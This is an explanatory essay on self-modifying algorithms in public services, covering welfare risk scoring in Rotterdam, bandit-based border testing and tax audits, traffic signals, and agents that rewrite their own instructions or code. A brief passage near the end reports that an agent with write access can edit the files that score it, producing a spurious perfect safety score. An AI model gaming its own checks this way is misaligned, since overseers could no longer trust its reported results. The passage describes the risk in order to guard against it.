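# Self-Modifying Algorithms in Public Services

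## What static and self-modifying algorithms are

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step rules for turning an input into an output. Public bodies run algorithms on computers to calculate payments, plan waste collection and choose which tax returns, visa applications or benefit claims an official should examine more closely. In early November 2023 the Dutch government's public register listed more than two hundred algorithms, according to Amnesty International's briefing on Dutch algorithm policy, *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023). The true number was higher, since registration was voluntary and most Dutch public bodies kept no register of their own.

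Static algorithms work the same way until someone installs a new version. Self-modifying algorithms change while they are in use. They adjust numbers, instructions or program code in response to new data, usually to score better on some measure, and no official reviews each adjustment before it takes effect. A public body may therefore test and approve a system in January but be handling cases with a different one by June. How much that matters depends on what has changed and on who, if anyone, agreed to it. The terms that lawmakers, standards bodies and campaigners use for such systems often leave both unclear.

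### A benefits office and its model

Take a benefits office that receives 100,000 claims a month and has staff to check 1,000 of them thoroughly. To pick the 1,000 it uses a *model*, a formula that turns facts about a claim into a score. A very simple one might be:

score = 1 × (months since the last check) + 0.5 × (percentage fall in declared income) + 8 × (changes of address in the past year)

A claimant whose last check was 20 months ago, whose income fell by 30 per cent and who moved house twice gets 20 + 15 + 16 = 51 points. The office ranks all claims by score and checks the top 1,000. If the thousandth claim has 48 points, then 48 is that month's *threshold*, and this claimant gets a letter.

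The numbers 1, 0.5 and 8 are the model's *parameters*. An official could choose them from experience, but in machine learning a computer sets them by *training*. It goes through old claims for which the office already knows the result of a check, tries out different parameters, and keeps those that would have ranked the wrong payments highest. Real models can have many thousands of parameters, none of them entered by hand. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, point out that the training procedure and the learned model are two separate algorithms, and that people use the word "algorithm" for either or both, which causes much of the confusion about systems that "learn". *Deployment* is when the office starts using the trained model on real claims.

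Training needs an *objective*, a measurable quantity to raise or lower. The office's purpose is to pay each person the right amount, but someone has to turn that into a number a computer can use, such as the share of the 1,000 checks that uncover an overpayment. That objective doesn't count underpayments. Levy and colleagues describe the same step in Santa Clara County, California, where a tool predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year, so that the county can offer them permanent housing first. High cost may well go together with high need, but a young person who costs little now and would suffer more over the long run can rank low. Whoever chose cost as the target made that policy choice, knowingly or not.

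### What the office owes the claimant

A public body needs a legal basis for its decisions. It must also treat like cases alike, give reasons, and leave the person affected a way to appeal. Amnesty International applies these requirements to decisions involving software, drawing on a 2021 publication of the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation. Amnesty says citizens must be able to see which data the authority used and how those data relate to the decision, because otherwise they cannot defend themselves against it.

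Picking a claim for checking often falls short of a formal decision, and the claimant may never learn what prompted the check. The city of Rotterdam, which used a model of this kind for its welfare checks, stresses that an income consultant, not the model, determined whether someone received benefits unlawfully, after an interview. Being picked could still be a heavy burden. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the technical account of a journalistic investigation into the Rotterdam model, describes document checks for some people and, for others, home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Amnesty therefore counts a choice to check someone as a decision, whether or not it has legal effect. Equal treatment rules apply to that choice too. In February 2023 the Court of Appeal in The Hague held, in a case on border controls, that ethnicity may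 play no part in selecting people for a check, even alongside other factors.

Now suppose that by March the parameters have changed to 1, 0.3 and 5. The claim that scored 51 in January would now score 20 + 9 + 10 = 39, which is below the threshold of 41, so no letter goes out. The treatment differs even though the facts and the law are the same. This may be defensible if recent checks have shown that moving house has little to do with wrong payments, because the March formula is then better. But a claimant who asks why she got a letter in January can get a true answer only if the office knows which parameters applied then, and an official will not find them in the March system.

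### What changes, and who approves it

Knowing what changes and who approves the change is enough to sort such systems. Five parts of a system can change, and the benefits office could see changes in any of them.

| What changes | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The weight on changes of address goes from 8 to 5 |
| Threshold | The cut-off score goes from 48 to 41 |
| Instructions | A written direction to a language model gains the line "ask for payslips first" |
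| Code | The program gains a step that compares bank account numbers across claims |
| Objective | The target moves from wrong payments found to euros recovered |

If only the weight on changes of address is new, the office can still cite the same three facts as reasons. New code can add a fact that nobody considered when the office approved the system, and a new objective changes the direction of every later adjustment. This ordering is only rough, because in a large model a fact that used to count for almost nothing can become decisive through a change in parameters alone.

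Writing the system as a series of versions helps show where approval comes in. Let θₜ be everything in month t that can affect an output, Dₜ the data received that month, and U the *update rule*, the procedure that turns an old version and new data into a new version.

- A *static* system keeps θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, month after month, until a person releases a new version.
- In a *retrained* system the update rule produces a candidate, θ′ = U(θₜ, Dₜ). The candidate goes into service only if a person approves it. Otherwise θₜ stays.
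- In a *self-modifying* system, also called dynamic, θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Dₜ), and no person approves the step.

A retrained system is therefore static between releases. It may apply the same update rule to the same data as a self-modifying system and arrive at the same parameters, so an engineer who had only the two model files could not tell which was which. The difference is whether the office's procedure includes a point at which somebody can look at θ′ and refuse it.

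People still write a self-modifying system's update rule, choose its objective and decide which data to feed in, but they do not see each result before it reaches claimants.

### Definitions in law and standards

Official definitions mostly cover when a system changes and leave out who approves the change. Article 3(1) of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as one that, among other features, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, in the explanatory preamble, ties adaptiveness to self-learning capabilities that allow a system to change while in use. Because of the word "may", a model that never changes after deployment can still be an AI system under the Act, so the definition covers both static and self-modifying systems. Neither passage mentions a person who approves the change. On a natural reading, a model that an official replaces once a year does not "change while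 in use", but it is unclear from the text whether the same is true of a model that an official replaces every morning.

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on artificial intelligence vocabulary, defines a narrower term, "continuous learning", as incremental training that takes place while a system is operating. This covers a model that adjusts its parameters to each day's claims. Read literally, it does not cover a program that rewrites its own instructions or code, because that involves no training, although such rewriting may affect claimants more.

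Medical device regulators distinguish "locked" from "adaptive" algorithms, terms the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out in a 2019 discussion paper on software that is itself a medical device. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA divided that process into two stages, learning and updating, with the update occurring when the new version goes into service. This is the official definition most relevant to the question of approval, since a person can intervene between the two stages.

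However, a static algorithm can fail the "same input, same result" test for a locked algorithm. A language model that chooses its words partly at random can give two different answers to the same question even though nothing in the model has changed.

Amnesty International uses the term "self-learning algorithms", which comes from the debate on Dutch public services. The glossary of its *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines them as algorithms that give a system the ability to learn from experience over time and to alter how it works "without these changes being explicitly programmed by humans". Taken literally, this definition covers retrained systems as much as self-modifying ones, because nobody programs the parameters of any trained model. Even if an official studies a refitted model for a month, compares it with the old one and signs for its release, no human has programmed the changes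 in it.

### "Self-learning" and the Rotterdam model

"Self-learning" can thus mean that a system learned its parameters from data, or that it keeps changing while in use. The European legislators use the word in the second sense. Amnesty International uses both in its 2023 briefing. It contrasts simple decision trees with complicated applications that have a self-learning ability, and adds "machine learning" in brackets, a term that covers any trained model. A few lines later it uses the second sense, warning that self-learning algorithms adapt to the context in which they operate, that nobody can predict how they will develop, and that they may begin to discriminate even if they did not at first. Amnesty's examples are the tax authority's risk model from the childcare benefits scandal and the Rotterdam welfare fraud model.

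Outsiders know the Rotterdam model unusually well because the city gave Lighthouse Reports the model file, the code that built it and, by accident, the training data. From 2017 the city used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that something was wrong with their benefit. The model used 315 variables, including age, language skills and caseworkers' own assessments, to produce a score between 0 and 1. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions. Each tree corrected for the errors of the trees before it. On average the city selected the 1,000 people with the highest scores for investigation. That is about 3 per cent of recipients, which is inconsistent with Lighthouse's other figure of the top 10 per cent.

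The available accounts agree that the model in service changed only from one year to the next. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the national register, states that the city redeveloped the model every year because each year brought new results from investigations. Lighthouse, which examined the model in service in 2020 and 2021, also describes annual retraining. In April 2021, two members of parliament asked the Dutch government whether the algorithm was self-learning. The government's answer, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), relays the city's denial. The city explained that training meant searching old investigations for patterns and testing those patterns on data set aside for the purpose, and that it always involved a human act.

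Two of these accounts come from the city, which had a reason to deny the charge in the weeks after its own court of audit criticised the model. Lighthouse obtained a finished model file, separate from the code that had built it, which is at least consistent with the denial. The yearly changes were not small. Lighthouse compared the list of variables for 2017–2018 with the list for 2020–2021 and found that 70 per cent were the same. The city told the journalists that it had changed the selection of variables four times before it withdrew the model in 2021. Choosing variables is work that people do, which again suggests that the system did not alter itself.

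As far as the evidence goes, Rotterdam ran a retrained system, but the evidence of approval is weak. The register entry names nobody who decided to release the trained model, and a human act during training is not the same as that decision. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* reported that the city had organised responsibility for the algorithm poorly and that outsiders could not trace which choices it had made on ethical questions. If nobody seriously considered whether a given year's model should go into service, the approval that separates a retrained system from a self-modifying one was largely a formality.

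The ambiguity has practical consequences because Amnesty wants a ban. It calls on the Dutch government to forbid self-learning algorithms in the use phase of public-sector systems where decisions have legal effect, affect people's rights and freedoms, or have a major impact on society. The same briefing distinguishes this phase from a development phase, in which developers design, train and test the algorithm before it is used to assess people. By that division, the Rotterdam model learned during development. A legislator who copied Amnesty's wording would have to decide whether the ban covers only algorithms that change during use or any algorithm trained on data. The first reading would have excluded the Rotterdam model, one of Amnesty's own two examples. The second would include every machine-learning model that informs a major public decision, even if the model has not changed since its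 approval.

Amnesty's reasons for the ban also concern both change in use and opacity. Amnesty fears that a system may start out fair and become discriminatory over time. It also objects that an official cannot explain an output if she cannot see how the algorithm works. This second objection applies even to a static algorithm, such as one made up of 500 decision trees. It has little force against a self-adjusting formula with three parameters, provided that the office prints out their current values every morning.

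A system can disadvantage a group without modifying itself. Lighthouse ran the fixed 2020–2021 model on two copies of the training data, one in which everybody had poor Dutch and one in which everybody had good Dutch. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often in the copy with poor Dutch. The training data was not representative of all welfare recipients in Rotterdam, so the ratio across the city may have been different.

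### Hard cases

Suppose that the benefits office refits its parameters every night on the checks completed that day, and that the new version takes over at six in the morning without sign-off. This is a self-modifying system. It is also adaptive in the FDA's sense, a case of continuous learning under ISO/IEC 22989, and a system that changes while in use under the AI Act. The official who installed the nightly job in January approved the update rule, but she could not have reviewed the version in service at the end of June, because it also depends on data that nobody had in January. An automatic test that blocks any refit with lower accuracy does not change the classification, because no person approves the new version and the test catches only the faults its author thought of. If the office adds a daily sign-off, the system becomes a retrained system. This shows a limit of any classification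 by procedure, since the sign-off counts even if the official approves every version without opening the file, which protects nobody.

A system whose threshold follows staff capacity is static if a fixed formula works out the cut-off score from each month's claims and staff. The office checks the top 1,000 claims, so the cut-off moves every month even if the parameters do not. When two of its ten checkers are ill, it may check only 800, and a claimant with 49 points who would have had a letter in a normal month hears nothing. Anyone who has that month's claims and staff numbers can still repeat the calculation. In Rotterdam, people set the number of checks beforehand. The city agrees the number of re-examinations with the city council each year, according to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *PIA Rapportage* (2023), a data protection assessment.

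The system would instead be self-modifying if the program raised its threshold after every week in which the checks found little, and began the next week from the raised value. The threshold would then be a parameter with its own update rule, and it would depend on the results of past cases as well as today's claims and staff numbers. The claimant with 49 points may not care which kind of system she has met, since even a static one can check a claim in one month and pass over an identical one in the next. She would notice the difference on appeal, when the office tries to reconstruct the cut-off.

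Fixed code can also read from a database that changes. If the database holds facts about the claimant, such as her declared income, a change in it is simply a new input. But a program might also look up a risk level for each employer in a table. If one employer's figure rises from 2 to 5, every claim from its workers moves up the ranking, even though the code is the same. The table works as a set of parameters and is part of the algorithm's version. If an official enters each figure by hand, the system is static, and each change creates a small new version. If the program recalculates the table from last month's checks and reads it back, the system is self-modifying, even if its code never changes. The distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms does not clearly classify these systems until someone decides whether the table is part of the input or part of the algorithm.

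Hosted language models complicate approval. The office may send claimants' letters for summary to a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, which runs on a supplier's computers. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer one, the summaries change, and the scores may change too. The system has not modified itself, and a person did approve the change, but that person works for the supplier. The *responsible authority*, the public body legally answerable for the decision, may not even know about it. By the strict wording this is a static system, since it stayed the same until a person released a new version, but the office is now using a version it has not tested. The second question therefore has to be who approves a change. If only the supplier does, the authority cannot vouch for the system it runs.

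An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as opening files or sending messages. For example, an agent might prepare claims for the checkers and keep a file of notes, which it reads at the start of every new claim. After a week of incomplete applications, it writes: "Seasonal workers often leave out payslips. Ask for these before anything else." The language model's parameters and the code haven't changed, but the next seasonal worker has to wait until her payslips arrive, although last week's applicant did not. The system is self-modifying because the note works as an instruction, and the agent wrote it without anyone's approval. This would probably not count as continuous learning under ISO/IEC 22989, because it involves no training, but the AI Act's wording about change while in use seems broad enough to cover it.

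Notes about a single claim that the program deletes when the claim closes are ordinary case records and don't affect anyone else. But the same file may also hold notes that affect other people's claims, so an office that wants to know whether its agent is static has to read what the agent has written there.

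## Public systems that learn from incoming cases

A benefits office can have a system that changes from one claim to the next without using an AI agent that keeps notes. The result of each completed check can adjust the parameters of the office's scoring formula. Engineers call this *online* learning because the system learns while it is in service. Some of these systems update after each case and others once a day.

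### One update, with numbers

A common update rule is the gradient step:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the error

The *error* measures how far the model's prediction was from what the check found. The *gradient* is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how fast the error changes as that parameter increases. Subtracting a small fraction of the gradient from the parameters moves each one in the direction that reduces the error. An engineer usually sets this fraction, called the *step size*, in advance.

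Take the office's January formula again, and suppose that the score is now a prediction of the overpayment in euros. An official checks the claimant who scored 51 and finds an overpayment of €31, so the prediction was 20 too high. If the error is half the square of that difference, the gradient for each weight is 20 times the claimant's own value for that fact. With a step size of 0.0002, the update looks like this:

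| Fact | Her value | Gradient | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since last check | 20 | 400 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Percentage fall in income | 30 | 600 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Changes of address | 2 | 40 | 8 | 7.992 |

The same facts now give 18.4 + 11.4 + 16.0 = 45.8. If that month's threshold is 48, the next person with an identical claim gets no letter. A single check caused the difference, without a decision by any official.

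The weight on changes of address barely moved, although they may have made the prediction wrong. The rule changes weights most where the claimant's numbers are largest, and months and percentages are larger numbers than counts of address changes. Engineers usually rescale the facts to avoid this. If the step size were ten times larger, at 0.002, the weights would become 0.2, −0.7 and 7.92, and the score would drop to about −1, which is further from 31 than the original 51. A larger fall in income would then lower a claimant's score. Small steps prevent such jumps, but the system then needs more cases to catch up with a real change.

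### Deciding which cases to learn from

The office finds out the truth only about the claims it checks, so the model cannot learn from its errors on claims that score below the threshold. If the office always checks the highest-scoring claims, a group that the model wrongly rates as safe may go unchecked for years.

Computer scientists study this as a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds can play the one that has paid best so far (*exploitation*) or try another to learn its odds (*exploration*). In a *contextual* bandit, the system also has facts about each option before it chooses, such as the contents of a tax return. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how this applies to public bodies. In each round, the authority has many cases, each with known features and a hidden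 *reward*, such as the tax that an audit would recover. It can learn a case's reward only by acting on it, and it can afford to act on only a small share of the cases.

One common aim is low *regret*, the gap between the reward from the best possible choices and the reward the office got. If an office checks 1,000 of 100,000 claims and finds 240 wrong payments, when the best 1,000 checks would have found 300, its regret is 60. The office can't know this figure, since it would have to check every claim to find the best 1,000.

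Thompson sampling is one way to divide checks between exploitation and exploration. Suppose the office has checked ten claims from employees, three of which were wrong, and two from self-employed people, both of which were correct. If it went by these error rates alone, it would check only employees from now on, although two checks provide very little evidence about the self-employed.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability curve for each group, covering all the error rates that the group might have. The curve is wide after a few checks and narrows as results come in. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the curve is a Beta distribution, with one plus the number of wrong claims as its first parameter and one plus the number of correct claims as its second:

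- Employees: Beta(4, 8), with an average of 0.33
- Self-employed: Beta(1, 3), with an average of 0.25

Before the next check, the computer draws a random rate from each curve and picks a claim from the group with the higher draw. Say the draws are 0.31 for employees and 0.42 for the self-employed. The computer then picks a self-employed person's claim, even though that group's average is lower. If her claim is correct, her group's curve becomes Beta(1, 4) and its average falls to 0.20. If it is wrong, the curve becomes Beta(2, 3) and its average rises to 0.40, which is higher than the employees' average.

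At the start, the self-employed have a 33 per cent chance of winning the draw. This falls to 24 per cent after one more correct claim and to about 3 per cent after ten in a row, assuming nothing changes for employees. So the office explores less as it learns more, and nobody has to set a schedule. But who gets a letter depends partly on chance, and the office would have to justify that to the recipient.

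### Border testing in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece wanted to reopen its borders but could test only about one in six arriving travellers for COVID-19. It used a bandit system called Eva to choose whom to test at 40 points of entry from 6 August to 30 October. In the peak months, Eva assigned about 5,400 tests a day. Its designers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, believe it was the first bandit used nationally for a high-stakes, public-facing decision (*Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*).

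Every travelling household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival. The form included the household's country and region of origin and the travellers' age groups and gender. Eva sorted travellers into types, mostly by country, and estimated the infected share of each type daily. It used only test results from the past two weeks, because epidemiologists advised that older results were of little use for estimating current infections.

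The raw share of positive tests was of little use for this. Typically about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, and for countries with few visitors one positive test could push the share up enormously. Bastani and colleagues calculated that the raw share had a typical error of about 18 per 1,000, which was worse than simply assuming that nobody was infected. Eva therefore pulled each estimate towards the average for all types:

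estimate = (S × average rate + positive tests) ÷ (S + number of tests)

A larger S pulls the estimate closer to the average. If S is 200 and the average rate is 2 per 1,000, a country with one positive result in 100 tests gets an estimate of (0.4 + 1) ÷ 300, or 4.7 per 1,000, while its raw share is 10 per 1,000. After another 100 tests with no positives, the estimate falls to 3.5 per 1,000. Eva calculated both S and the average from the recent data, so they also changed over time.

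The designers had tried a more powerful machine-learning method, gradient boosting, on 67,154 data points from the two weeks before 1 September. They added one invented positive case from one country and retrained the model. The estimated rate for a second country fell by 81 per cent, and the rate for a third rose by 504 per cent. The second country's estimated rate had been above 3 per cent, high enough to prompt talks about its travel rules. No epidemiologist could have explained to a minister why an infected traveller from elsewhere made that country look safe. The designers wanted a formula in which an extra positive case never lowers any estimate, and they proved that theirs has this property when the number of types is very large.

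Eva then distributed the day's tests using an index for each type, which combined the estimated infection rate with the value of learning more about that type over the next day. Most tests went to the types with the highest rates, and each of the other types got a few. At first, some Greek officials thought these exploratory tests were a waste. The designers persuaded them with a chart of the uncertainty around each estimate, which showed that a country with a moderate estimate might actually have a high rate.

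Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results. During that time, an ordinary bandit algorithm would have kept testing a type of traveller it had little data on, because the first results would not yet have arrived. On the data for 1 September, it would have tested more than half of the arrivals of a type with 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30 per cent of a type with 2.89. Eva avoided this by accounting for the information expected from pending tests, and it tested nearly everyone of the riskier type.

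The update rule and the two-week window stayed the same from day to day. The laboratory contracts and the network that carried samples also stayed the same, as the designers considered them too expensive and risky to change mid-season. The estimates and the distribution of tests changed daily, and the list of types could change too. The procedure for defining types could have split travellers by age or gender if their test results had differed enough, but over the summer it only separated a handful of regions from their countries. Officials followed the estimates on a dashboard and used them to decide on travel rules, but Bastani and colleagues do not describe a sign-off before each day's estimates took effect. Based on their description, Eva was a self-modifying system that people supervised closely.

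In August and September, Eva found about 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing, Greece's original plan, would have found with the same number of tests. In the off-peak season the factor was 1.36. The team also compared Eva with rules that test travellers in proportion to their country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these rules would have in the peak months, and about 1.1 times as many afterwards. Perhaps the choice of whom to test mattered less once fewer people travelled and tests covered a larger share of them.

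The system's own designers reconstructed these figures in a partner paper, because Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva. The figures also do not show how much of the gain came from updating. Random testing uses no information about travellers, and the rules based on published statistics change whenever the statistics do. A version of Eva frozen in early August would have been a better comparison for measuring the effect of updating.

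### Tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides each year which tax returns to audit. It wants to recover unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid in total, including by people it never audits. It has traditionally done these tasks separately. Operational audits target suspicious returns, while the National Research Program selects about 15,000 returns a year by stratified random sampling and examines them almost line by line.

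Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one system could do both. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year a selection method could "audit" 600 of more than 10,000 returns. The researchers revealed what the real auditors had found a year later, because real audits take time. They ran every method on 20 different samples of the data.

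A *greedy* method picks the returns with the highest predicted adjustment. An *ε-greedy* method does the same for most audits but chooses a fixed share, ε, at random. The team's own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, uses chance in every selection instead of setting aside a random share. It predicts the adjustment for every return, sorts the returns into bins by predicted risk and draws a bin at random, with better odds for the riskier bins. It then picks a return at random from that bin. An adjustable setting determines how strongly the odds favour high risk.

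Every return thus has a known chance of selection, which makes an unbiased estimate possible. Suppose 100 risky returns each have a 1 in 2 chance of an audit and hide $1,000 on average, while 900 ordinary returns each have a 1 in 18 chance and hide $100 on average. The IRS would audit about 50 of each. The average amount hidden in the audited returns would be $550, nearly three times the true average of $190. Counting each audited risky return as 2 returns and each audited ordinary return as 18 gives the correct total of $190,000 for all 1,000 returns.

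| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| ε-greedy | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

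All four targeted methods found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and they selected fewer people who owed nothing. The differences in revenue between the four are within the margin of error. Exploration was apparently unnecessary for revenue in this test, perhaps because the returns changed so much from year to year that even the greedy method kept getting new kinds of cases. Henderson and colleagues warn that this may not hold with a larger population and budget.

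Exploration did matter for the estimate. The greedy method, which used its model to fill in the unaudited returns, missed the true average by 16.4 per cent. Adaptive Bin Sampling was almost exactly right on average, but its individual runs varied widely. Combining average error and spread, as the square root of the sum of their squares, gives about 19 per cent for greedy and 31 per cent for the higher-revenue version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. A single run of the unbiased method could therefore easily be further from the truth. Henderson and colleagues still prefer it because the IRS and federal guidelines put great weight on unbiased estimates, and because a consistent bias does not cancel out over the years. This is a policy choice, and a finance ministry that cared more about being close each year might reasonably choose ε-greedy.

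Exploration also burdens some people more than others. The researchers tried an *optimistic* method, which favours tax returns with uncertain predictions. Predictions were less certain for high incomes, so this method selected more people with high incomes than the greedy method did, but it found no more unpaid tax.

This was a simulation on old audits. Henderson and colleagues state that the IRS would not use any of their models directly to select audits, although it was drawing on this and related research to improve its methods. The IRS has since begun piloting artificial intelligence to choose returns for its research audits, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), but this does not show that it adopted Adaptive Bin Sampling. For ordinary audits, TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reported that the IRS trained its selection models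 on current tax returns and did not rely on past audit results, so as of August 2025 audit findings were not automatically changing whom the IRS selected next. TIGTA recommended that the IRS use past audit results to monitor and improve the models.

### Traffic signals

Computers have adjusted working traffic signals for decades. SCOOT, short for Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique, came out of British government research in the 1970s. Detectors in the road register approaching vehicles, and a computer estimates the queue at each light. Shortly before a light changes, the program compares changing on time with changing a few seconds earlier or later, and chooses the option that should cause the least queueing. It also makes small adjustments to the length of the signal cycle and to the delay between green lights at neighbouring junctions.

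SCOOT's signal timings are parameters that it updates by rule, starting from their current values, without a person approving each change. This makes it a self-modifying system, though a tightly limited one. Engineers set the shortest and longest permitted green and the safety gap between conflicting greens. The program cannot alter these limits, and it does not rewrite its method of estimating queues.

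SCOOT also has an easier learning problem than a benefits office. Its detectors register vehicles on every approach, whether the light is red or green, so the system doesn't need to experiment to learn about the roads it did not favour. If it gets a timing wrong, drivers lose some seconds and it can correct the error in the next cycle, but a benefits office can't undo a home visit in which investigators searched a family's laundry basket.

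### How common such systems are

Henderson and colleagues wrote in their 2022 tax study that public bodies had not widely adopted bandits. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* reviewed a broader family of methods that learn from the results of their own actions, and found that only a few of the studies it covered had solved large problems in practice. It described Eva as an impressive exception, and it found no government that had based a measure such as a lockdown solely on these methods.

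Official inventories are likely to include systems that academic reviews miss because nobody has written a paper about them. But a system's purpose and stage of development do not show whether its model changes in service, or whether a person approves the change. *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*, a PYMNTS trade press report on GAO findings from March 2026, reports that the number of AI uses at the IRS rose from 10 in August 2022 to 126. Of these, 61 per cent were still in development, which leaves about 49 in operation. A tool for answering taxpayers' questions could count as one use in operation whether it was static, retrained or self-modifying.

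GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that the IRS inventory omitted some of the agency's uses of AI. A GAO supplement (2026) describes the 57 uses that the IRS could make public as of June 2025. If both counts refer to the same inventory, outsiders can examine fewer than half of the entries.

The voluntary Dutch register has a similar problem, since we cannot tell from its total how many of the algorithms changed while in use. Even Rotterdam's entry, which mentions the yearly redevelopment, leaves out who approved each new model.

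New York City had trouble at an earlier stage, when it tried to define an automated decision system. According to Levy and colleagues, a task force on these systems, set up in 2018, could not agree in its first months on what qualified, including whether an Excel spreadsheet did. The city was reluctant to provide data on the systems it used, so the members had to debate definitions in the abstract.

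Public auditors can examine a system directly, without waiting for an agency to describe it. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, 2021), a study of more than 40 accountability policies, mentions work by the national audit offices of Sweden, the Netherlands and France, but describes audits of public algorithms at the time as largely ad hoc. When auditors pick systems one by one, often because something has gone wrong, the systems they audit are not a representative sample.

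The evidence suggests that systems which adjust their own parameters are rarely used in decisions about individual people, and that retraining by staff, as in Rotterdam, is more common. This conclusion is tentative because the research is some years old and comes mostly from a few specialists, and because software agents that keep their own notes can change while in use without anyone thinking of them as learning systems. A register could settle much of the question if every entry stated what can change while the system is in use and who must approve the change first.

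### The harm done by never updating

A static system can do harm too, because the world changes around it, a problem called *drift*. Suppose 300 of the office's 1,000 monthly checks find a wrong payment in January. In spring the city demolishes several housing blocks, and thousands of honest claimants have to move. The formula, unchanged since the office tested and approved it, still gives 8 points for each change of address, so these people fill the top of the ranking, and by June only 150 checks find a wrong payment. Each month the office now investigates 150 more people for nothing and misses wrong payments it would have caught before.

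Eva's designers treated test results as informative for only two weeks, so by the end of August, a ranking of countries frozen on 6 August would have rested entirely on results they considered out of date. Tax changes more slowly, but people do invent new tax shelters, and *Beyond Ads*, by Henderson and colleagues, says an agency may miss these if it only exploits what it already knows. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* recommends that the IRS measure how its models for individual returns perform and correct any drift.

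*Beyond Ads* also argues for adaptation on grounds other than drift. An authority that assesses an algorithm before using it has to guess the consequences, but one that assesses it afterwards may already have done damage. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a system that proceeds in rounds can ease this dilemma, much as an adaptive clinical trial can move patients away from a treatment that is not working. Making some of the system's decisions at random helps researchers see the effects of its choices. They also warn of an "advertisement fallacy", because methods that work for placing online adverts may fail in government, where results arrive late and the law sets several aims at once.

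An authority can collect random checks, measure drift and refit its model, and still have an official compare the new version with the old before approving its release. This review takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on how fast the cases change and how soon results come in. SCOOT adjusts traffic signals within seconds, so a person could not approve each change. Eva had new results every day, and a delay of even a few days might have let infected travellers through, though somebody could perhaps have reviewed the estimates each morning. Most tax audits take about a year to produce a result, so spending a month reviewing a new model would add little to the delay. The benefits office is more like the tax authority than the traffic lights in this respect. If it refits its formula every month and gives an official two days to examine the result, it will use the old version on claimants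 for two days longer.

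## Software agents that edit their own instructions or code

The benefits office's formula has three weights, and an update can only change their values. An agent built on a language model has many more parts that can change. It works from written instructions, notes on earlier cases and a set of tools, which are small programs for jobs such as opening a file or searching a database. Ordinary code connects these parts to the language model, whose parameters engineers also call *weights*. Everything except the model's weights is text, which a language model can write, so an agent with permission to save files can rewrite its own instructions, notes, tools and connecting code.

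### Propose, test, keep

Suppose the office's agent prepares claims for the checkers, and the office wants more of the files to be complete. Its engineers set aside 200 closed claims as a test, and the current version prepares 140 of them completely. A self-improvement loop could then run like this:

1. The agent reads the records of its failures and proposes a change, such as an instruction to ask for payslips first.
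2. A program makes a copy of the agent with this change.
3. The copy prepares the 200 test claims, and a scoring program counts the complete files.
4. If the count is above 140, the copy replaces the original. Otherwise the program deletes the copy.

This makes the agent self-modifying, unless an official has to release the winning copy.

A higher count doesn't always mean the new version is better. A language model's output is partly random, so the same version might complete 140 files one day and 146 the next. Out of twenty useless proposals, at least one will probably beat 140 by luck. A larger test reduces this problem but costs more.

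The loop also needs parts that the agent cannot change, which here are the test claims, the scoring program, the rule for keeping a copy and the agent's access rights. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a perfect safety score that turned out to be an artefact. It warns that an agent can edit the files that score it if it has write access to them, so the protection has to come from outside the agent.

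A ban on an agent editing its own instructions also has to cover the notes it keeps in memory. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), these notes can become part of the agent's prompt, a limit on its plans, an input to a tool or a rule in its workflow.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a software-writing agent repeatedly edit its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design described in *Goedel Machines* that would change itself only after proving the change useful. Zhang and colleagues tested changes instead of requiring a proof. They chose a coding agent because they assumed that getting better at programming would make it better at improving itself, since that involves editing its own code.

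The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. It could change its Python code, including its prompts and tools, but not the language model, the test tasks or the rules of the search.

The search doesn't just keep the latest or best agent. It stores every working version in an archive and draws the next parents from it at random, with these weights:

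weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

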